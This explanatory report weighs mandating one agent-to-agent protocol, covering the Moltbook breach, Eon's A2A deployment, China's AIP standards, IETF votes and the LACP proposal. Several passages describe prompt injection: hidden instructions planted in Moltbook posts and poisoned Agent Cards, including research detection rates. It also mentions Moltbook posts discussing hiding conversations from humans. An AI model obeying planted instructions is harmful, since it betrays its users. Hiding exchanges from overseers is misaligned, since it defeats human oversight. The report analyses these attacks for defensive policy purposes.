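Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, is the best-known case of many agents on one platform. Most of them ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. An agent joined by reading a file of instructions from the site, including one to come back every few hours for more. Whoever controlled that file could therefore send instructions to every agent that followed it.

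Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's main database. The site's public code contained a key to the database, and Schlicht had not set the rules that should have limited what the key could do. The database held 1.5 million login tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, some of which contained passwords and keys for other services. An outsider could use an agent's token to post as that agent. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts to insert instructions that every agent reading them would see. Schlicht's team fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it.

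Moltbook's agents sent ordinary web requests to one company's server rather than using A2A, and the failure was in that server. Using four protocols would not have prevented the failure if all four had connected to the same database. A mandatory national register of agents could fail in the same way.

Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway also found 506 posts on the site with hidden instructions for other agents, about 2.6% of the posts they sampled. This count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the instructions. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, attacks of this kind mostly failed to spread on a simulated social network.

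Moltbook is poor evidence about collusion. Some posts that attracted a lot of attention discussed hiding conversations from humans. But Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and the site had no way to check that a post came from an AI, so a person could have written any of these posts.

### Eon's agents

Schifter's account is still the most detailed public description of A2A in daily use. Schifter's team at Eon had to find its own way to carry the user's identity and the sources behind an answer. The account also shows how little of an agent system may need a common protocol. About twenty of Eon's specialist agents run inside one program and call each other directly. A2A connects only the agents that had to be separate: one that holds passwords the main assistant shouldn't have, one that answers questions about a customer's data and changes on a different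 schedule, and agents that customers have built and want to plug in.

Schifter writes that her team could have written its own connection for the first two. Only the customer's agent made a shared protocol necessary, because Eon will never see its code. This fits Dougherty's observation about agents on a single machine. A standard helps most when agents communicate between organisations, and a mandate that also covered traffic inside a company would impose burdens there for little benefit.

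The missing identity affected access as well as accuracy. Eon's data agent reads a customer's records with the access rights of the person who asked. If the question arrives without that person's identity, the agent has to answer as a general service account, which may be allowed to see more or less than that person. A hotel group's agent could make the same mistake and show a junior employee every guest's records.

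Eon also added two precautions against agents it didn't write. Administrators can decide whether the main assistant may use an outside agent on its own or only when a user asks for it by name. The software also checks every address it receives, to stop an outside agent from directing it into Eon's private network. A2A left both precautions up to Eon, so a less careful company could have skipped them.

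The first precaution addresses a real weakness. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) showed that an attacker can hide instructions in the card that an assistant reads when it chooses an agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten ways to abuse a card, some subtler than hidden instructions, such as inventing an accuracy rate to make an agent look better than its rivals. When the researchers planted attacks in real cards, the best AI model they tried caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a second set of invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, so a company that screened cards with a weak model could miss most of them.

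### Why A2A has so few incidents

These attacks on Agent Cards were demonstrations, and no one appears to have publicly documented an attack on a live A2A system by early December 2026. MCP has a long list of vulnerabilities, but this difference doesn't show that A2A is safer.

Padilla found about one vulnerability for every six MCP servers he tested. At the same rate, the 310 agents with public A2A cards would have about 50. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of live A2A agents, so those flaws could exist unrecorded. A2A's record may be clean only because few people use or examine it, and a mandate would probably increase both use and scrutiny.

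Commercial interests also affect the record. OX sells protection against the flaw it found and advertised that protection in the same announcement. This gives OX a reason to favour the largest estimate of the damage, though other companies patched their products in response, which supports the finding itself. Companies that suffer a break-in often have reasons to keep quiet. The foundation that runs A2A published Eon's account on its website, and it is less likely to publish the story of a company that gave up on the protocol.

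Even complete incident reports wouldn't show whether one protocol is safer than several. That would require counts of both agents and incidents in two similar groups, one using a single protocol and the other using several. No such groups exist. MCP has no rival of similar size for connecting agents to tools, and A2A's public agents number in the hundreds. Comparing MCP with A2A doesn't help either, because they serve different purposes. For example, A2A agents don't start programs on each other's machines, so the stdio flaw has no direct counterpart there.

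Before they decide on a mandate, regulators could start collecting incident reports that each name the protocol, the library and its version, and the model involved. Investigators could then separate a flaw in a shared specification from a bug in one product, and see whether attacks that succeeded on several protocols had all relied on the same model.

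## What governments and standards bodies are doing and proposing

No government appears to have made a single agent-to-agent protocol compulsory. China has gone furthest in that direction, but it plans to enforce rules about agents' identities, not the format of their messages.

### China's seven documents

On 26 June 2026 China published GB/Z 185-2026, a series that sets out its own protocol family, AIP. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided a state standards institute and more than 70 companies in writing it. The ministry's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) says that MCP and A2A have not led to an international consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs. The series covers more than A2A does.

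| Part | Subject | Nearest equivalent in A2A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture: users, agents and the services around them | Client and server |
| 2 | Identity codes | None; agents go by their web addresses |
| 3 | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Ordinary web logins, chosen by each operator |
| 4 | Descriptions of what an agent can do | Agent Card |
| 5 | Discovery | A fixed address for the card; no standard catalogue |
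| 6 | One-to-one, group and mixed interaction | Messages and tasks between a client and a server |
| 7 | Use of outside tools | Left to MCP |

Under AIP, the Lisbon hotel would first apply to a registration provider. The provider would verify the hotel's agent, then open an account, assign the agent a unique code and issue its credentials. The hotel would then register a description of the agent's skills so that a traveller's agent could find it. The two agents would have to authenticate each other before any other exchange. A2A requires the hotel's agent to check the traveller's agent's credentials, but the traveller's agent may have only the hotel's web certificate to check, because signing an Agent Card is optional.

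The provider could later suspend or revoke the account. This would fill a gap, since all five protocols that Zheng and colleagues modelled failed their check on withdrawing credentials. But anyone who broke into a registration provider could issue valid identities to impostors. In its explanation, the ministry also doesn't say whether a customer's identity travels along a delegation chain. If it doesn't, a hotel could know that a registered broker's agent was calling without knowing whether any traveller had approved the charge.

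### Guidance now, compulsion later

None of this is binding yet. In China's numbering system, the prefix GB alone marks a compulsory standard, while GB/Z marks guidance. Chinese companies can still choose another protocol, as Huawei did when it adopted A2A for its phone assistant.

The Standardization Administration of China plans to make the identity code standards compulsory after pilot organisations test them and report back, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The agency also plans standards for auditing agents and for trading by agents, but it is unclear whether these will be compulsory. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a Chinese identifier. It also thinks China will probably propose its agent protocols to international bodies such as ISO and the ITU.

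Three Chinese agencies issued a policy in May 2026 that supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which relays an account in the magazine Caixin, reports that the agencies also want faster work on national and industry standards, including AIP, and are exploring a registration platform for agents. The policy lists the mandatory standards and the work on AIP separately, so a hospital might eventually have to use AIP, or it might only have to meet rules on patient data and could choose its own protocol.

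Running pilots before requiring anyone to comply is more cautious than the US government's approach to GOSIP. But the May policy also supports a target of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027. If uptake approaches that level before the pilots finish, many agents will already depend on the identity codes, so mistakes in the codes will be harder to correct.

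China's reasons are partly commercial. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, cites state television as saying that standard components would cut companies' development costs and get products to market sooner. The ministry makes similar claims about cost, and others about security and traceability, but gives no figures for any of them. The pilots could provide figures if the government published the results.

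### The United States leaves the choice to industry

The US government shares China's worry about fragmentation but has not picked a protocol. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, set out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and the United States lead in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and funding or carrying out research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security and identity that spring and planned meetings about barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

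American officials have also given identity early attention. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for managing agents' identities. It is the second part of a NIST series that also covers authentication and authorisation. Such principles can influence what companies build and what federal agencies buy, but they aren't binding.

The voluntary approach is weakest for fixes that work only if everyone adopts them, such as a token that carries the user's identity along a delegation chain. NIST can recommend the token but can't require brokers to pass it on.

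### The IETF's vote

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes voluntary standards such as TLS, began with a broad plan for agents. Its post *Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes a side meeting in Montreal that drew 125 people in person and about as many online. The post argues that a standards body's design usually spreads further than a single vendor's because more people have had a say in it. It also warns that users asked to confirm each step may get so many requests that they stop reading them.

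On a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Raggett summarised the draft plan for a working group as it stood in January 2026. The group would describe a general framework, write a protocol for long-running sessions, and write a full protocol for agents to work together, probably with A2A as the baseline.

By July the supporters, who came from companies including Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba, were proposing something narrower, a framework and a session protocol that would sit underneath A2A and MCP. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the July meeting, describes the aim as building blocks that open-source projects could adopt. In one of the supporters' examples, a traveller tells her agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right agents through several companies without disturbing the rest of the trip, and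 the supporters argued that existing web protocols don't handle this well.

The IETF attendance list shows 368 people at the meeting in Vienna on 23 July. The chairs took eight shows of hands, according to the draft minutes (IETF, 2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and worth solving? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
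| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a working group, and about the same proportion thought its scope was wrong. If roughly the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them voted for the group despite rejecting its scope. One supporter, Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, said that people shouldn't confuse "correct" with "complete". The votes were not binding. The last two rows are also a reason for caution, since more than three times as many people offered to write or review the documents as offered to build anything from them.

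### What the IETF couldn't agree on

Some participants doubted that agents needed a new layer. One asked why anyone would rebuild A2A and MCP on top of it, since both already manage sessions and context. Another pointed out that MCP was about to drop sessions at the protocol level. Others wanted a narrower scope. Brian Trammell suggested finding the minimum set of features that agents need and existing protocols lack, and said the group could define what a context identifier means in a way that would fit into A2A. That could improve safety, because A2A's contexts have no owners and a shared definition could require each context to have one.

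Stephen Farrell said the information about who has authorised what gets very complicated as it passes between agents, and nobody had shown that it could be handled safely. He suggested waiting until somebody had. Naveed Ihsanullah raised a related problem with auditing. An audit is useful only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent, even after sessions end and credentials expire, but the proposal left identity to other groups that deal with short-lived credentials.

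These objections also apply to a mandate, because a government that required one protocol today would have to settle questions about scope, authority and responsibility that several hundred specialists left open.

The IETF's official page for the proposed group, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, listed it as "Not chartered yet" before the Vienna meeting. Afterwards, the official in charge promised a new mailing list and encouraged more work on the charter. The group does not appear to have been chartered by the next meeting, in San Francisco in November.

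Participants in San Francisco often discussed identity, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Working groups on logins and on the identity of running software took it up, and a separate session covered traceability. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) had requested that session in May because agents increasingly act for users across several services and organisations, which makes accountability hard to establish. The IETF turned down the request on 6 July, but the session on the topic took place four months later.

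The IETF has also approved a separate session on discovery. Farrel (2026) proposed it in *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities* for systems whose parts don't know in advance where to find each other. Different people are therefore responsible for the work on finding agents, the work on identifying them and the work on recording what they do. If these efforts succeed, a regulator could require the use of one without the others.

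### Australia's three settings

On 10 August 2026, Australia's government published *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report its industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to any policy, but it identifies who could act on each risk and where no existing organisation can.

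The safety tradeoffs of mandating one protocol depend on how much governance the agents share. A single organisation that runs all the agents can change any of them. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents, and the rules must handle conflicting interests. On the open Internet, no central authority governs everyone.

One company controls all of Eon's twenty or so specialist agents, so a legal mandate on how they communicate would add little. A travel marketplace can require a protocol in its contracts and remove a hotel that doesn't comply. The argument for a mandate is stronger when a traveller's agent contacts a hotel it has never dealt with, because neither side can set rules for the other. But attackers can also join most easily in that setting, and a regulator would find the law hardest to enforce there.

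### A standard modelled on telephone networks

Xin Li, Mengbing Liu and Chau Yuen, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argued for a single standard in a 2025 position paper. Agent Communications Vault's *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* summarises their argument. They compare today's competing agent protocols to the "protocol wars" between computer networks from the 1970s to the 1990s, and warn that the divisions will become entrenched unless the field agrees on a common design soon. Their model is mobile phone networks, where international bodies agreed on standards that included encryption and a SIM card to identify each subscriber.

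LACP, a proposed protocol, has three layers. The top layer allows a few types of message, such as PLAN, ACT and OBSERVE, which contain the details specific to each kind of business. The middle layer signs and numbers messages, and the bottom layer carries them. Cryptographic protection is mandatory in every layer.

The signatures reveal whether an agent in the middle has altered a message, which TLS can't do. Suppose the traveller's agent asks a travel agency's agent for a room at up to €180 a night. TLS protects the request on its way to the agency, and again from the agency to the hotel, but the agency's agent decrypts it in between and could change €180 to €280. If the traveller's agent has signed the request, the hotel's agent can detect the change. The numbering lets the hotel recognize a payment request it has already received, so it charges the card only once.

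LACP also uses a two-phase commit, a standard way to keep a transaction from being half completed. In a travel booking, for example, the hotel and the airline each promise to hold a reservation, and the coordinator confirms both only after it has both promises, so the traveller shouldn't end up with a room and no flight.

The researchers built a prototype that rejected altered and replayed messages. It increased the time taken for large messages by about 3% and the amount of data sent by about 30%, which would be acceptable for most bookings.

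The strongest argument for LACP is that its protections are compulsory, since operators often skip optional ones, as Padilla's tests of MCP servers showed. But the telephone industry is a mixed precedent. It also produced SS7, which didn't authenticate senders. GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, authenticated phones to the network but not the network to phones, so attackers could set up fake base stations. Everyone using GSM shared this flaw until later standards corrected it.

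The protocol wars are an awkward example for supporters of a mandate because TCP/IP won while the US government was requiring its agencies to buy rival OSI products. Li and his co-authors favour standards set by industry consensus, which are different from legal mandates. A regulator could also require signed requests and transaction numbers in every agent protocol without choosing LACP or any other protocol. Neither measure would stop a dishonest hotel from signing a message that contained a prompt injection.

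### Why others expect several layers

Sander and colleagues expect a layered set of protocols rather than a single one, because they doubt that one design can be the most versatile, the cheapest to run and the easiest to adopt. Agora's designers had already identified the conflict among these goals.

Hotel bookings show why these goals conflict. Free text can express any request and almost any agent can read it, but a language model has to process every message. A booking form with fixed fields takes much less computing, but it can't be used to ask about a lost suitcase. Developers could add a separate form for every purpose, but each new agent would then have to support hundreds of forms to communicate with all the others.

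A layered set of protocols avoids making a single choice for everyone. For example, agents could share a way to prove their identity, while hotels used one set of forms and hospitals another. LACP is also layered and leaves room for specialised content, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly on how much to include in the part everybody shares.

This argument is about performance and convenience, though, and a regulator might accept a slower protocol if it were safer. Sander and colleagues list privacy and policy enforcement as gaps that still need research. Everyone would also still depend on the same identity layer, so a serious flaw in it would affect hotels and hospitals alike. That layer would at least be smaller than a complete protocol and so easier to review. The connections between layers need review as well, since Zheng and colleagues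 found that most of the security properties they checked failed when one protocol fed into another.

### Six narrower requirements

A government could require only one part of the system, or attach conditions that limit the damage a mandate can do.

| Requirement | Benefit it keeps | Risk it avoids or reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only | Investigators can recognise an agent and have its credentials withdrawn | A flawed message format that exposes every agent |
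| Common log format | Investigators can join different companies' records | A shared way into live agents |
| Security outcomes, with any protocol | A minimum level of protection for customers | Having to keep using a flawed protocol |
| Conformance tests | Agents that follow the same standard can work together | Products that claim to follow a standard but don't |
| Several independent implementations | The reach of one standard | A bug in one library that affects everyone |
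| Review date | The benefits of the mandate while it works | An outdated rule that stays because nobody reconsiders it |

An identity requirement is the closest to what China plans. Regulators would first have to decide what counts as one agent. Flanagan notes that existing login standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. If every copy of a travel assistant shares a code, an investigator can learn which product made a booking but not whose copy it was. Giving each copy its own code would make both tracing and surveillance easier. Deciding what counts as one agent is harder when an agent starts a second one to do part of a job and shuts it down a minute later.

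Flanagan's main concern is that services could combine what they know about a person. An agent might look for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets its user to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. No single company needs all of those facts, but a permanent code would help companies combine them. OpenID Connect, one of the login systems that A2A supports, can already partly address this by giving each service a different identifier for the same user. A registrar could keep the link between the identifiers and disclose it only under a court order. The registrar would then hold very sensitive data, and agents would still need a separate way to prove that someone had authorised a purchase.

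A log requirement would help with questions of authority if each record showed who had approved the action. An IETF draft on audit records lists financial transactions and long-running agents among its use cases. One design would have each company keep its own records and store a hash of each message. If the travel agency received a request for 14 March and sent the hotel one for 15 March, an investigator could ask for both messages and use the hashes to check that nobody had altered them since. The agents could use any protocol that carried a common identifier for the job. Keeping records at each company would avoid a central database like the one that made the US securities audit trail an attractive target. A company could still lose its records or leave something out, so the law would need penalties for gaps.

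Laws that require security outcomes let companies choose how to achieve them. A law might require that one hotel guest can't read another's booking, and that an agent can't spend more than its user has allowed. China's May policy similarly bars agents from exceeding the authority their users have given them. An inspector could test the booking rule by logging in as one guest and asking for another's details, whatever protocol the hotel used. Companies could drop a flawed protocol immediately, as long as they still passed the test. However, this approach doesn't help agents on different protocols understand each other, and the law would have to define "secure" or "reasonable" in terms an inspector can check.

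Conformance tests work best for mistakes that a program can recognise. An automatic check at publication would probably have caught most of the faults that API Evangelist found in public Agent Cards. But a test based only on the specification can reject a safer product, as the Wi-Fi flaw showed. The rules should therefore let a company depart from the standard if it can show that its product is at least as safe and still works with other products.

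Requiring several independent implementations is harder, because no single company is responsible for how many exist. A government could refuse to make a standard compulsory until at least two separately written versions had worked together in real use. The IETF already applies a similar test before it grants its highest status, Internet Standard. The government could also pay for a second library and favour it in public purchasing. Only 42 people in Vienna were willing to implement the proposed agent protocols, so some public money might be necessary. Independent versions would still share any mistake in the specification.

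A review date limits how long a bad choice of protocol can last. The strictest form is a sunset clause, which ends the mandate unless the government renews it. An ordinary review leaves the mandate in place while officials decide, which is easier for companies to plan around but also easier to ignore. Neither is fast enough for a dangerous flaw. If reviews happen every two years and someone finds a flaw a month after one, agents could have to keep using the flawed protocol for 23 months. The law would also need to let a named official suspend the requirement within days, and companies would need to have another protocol ready to use.
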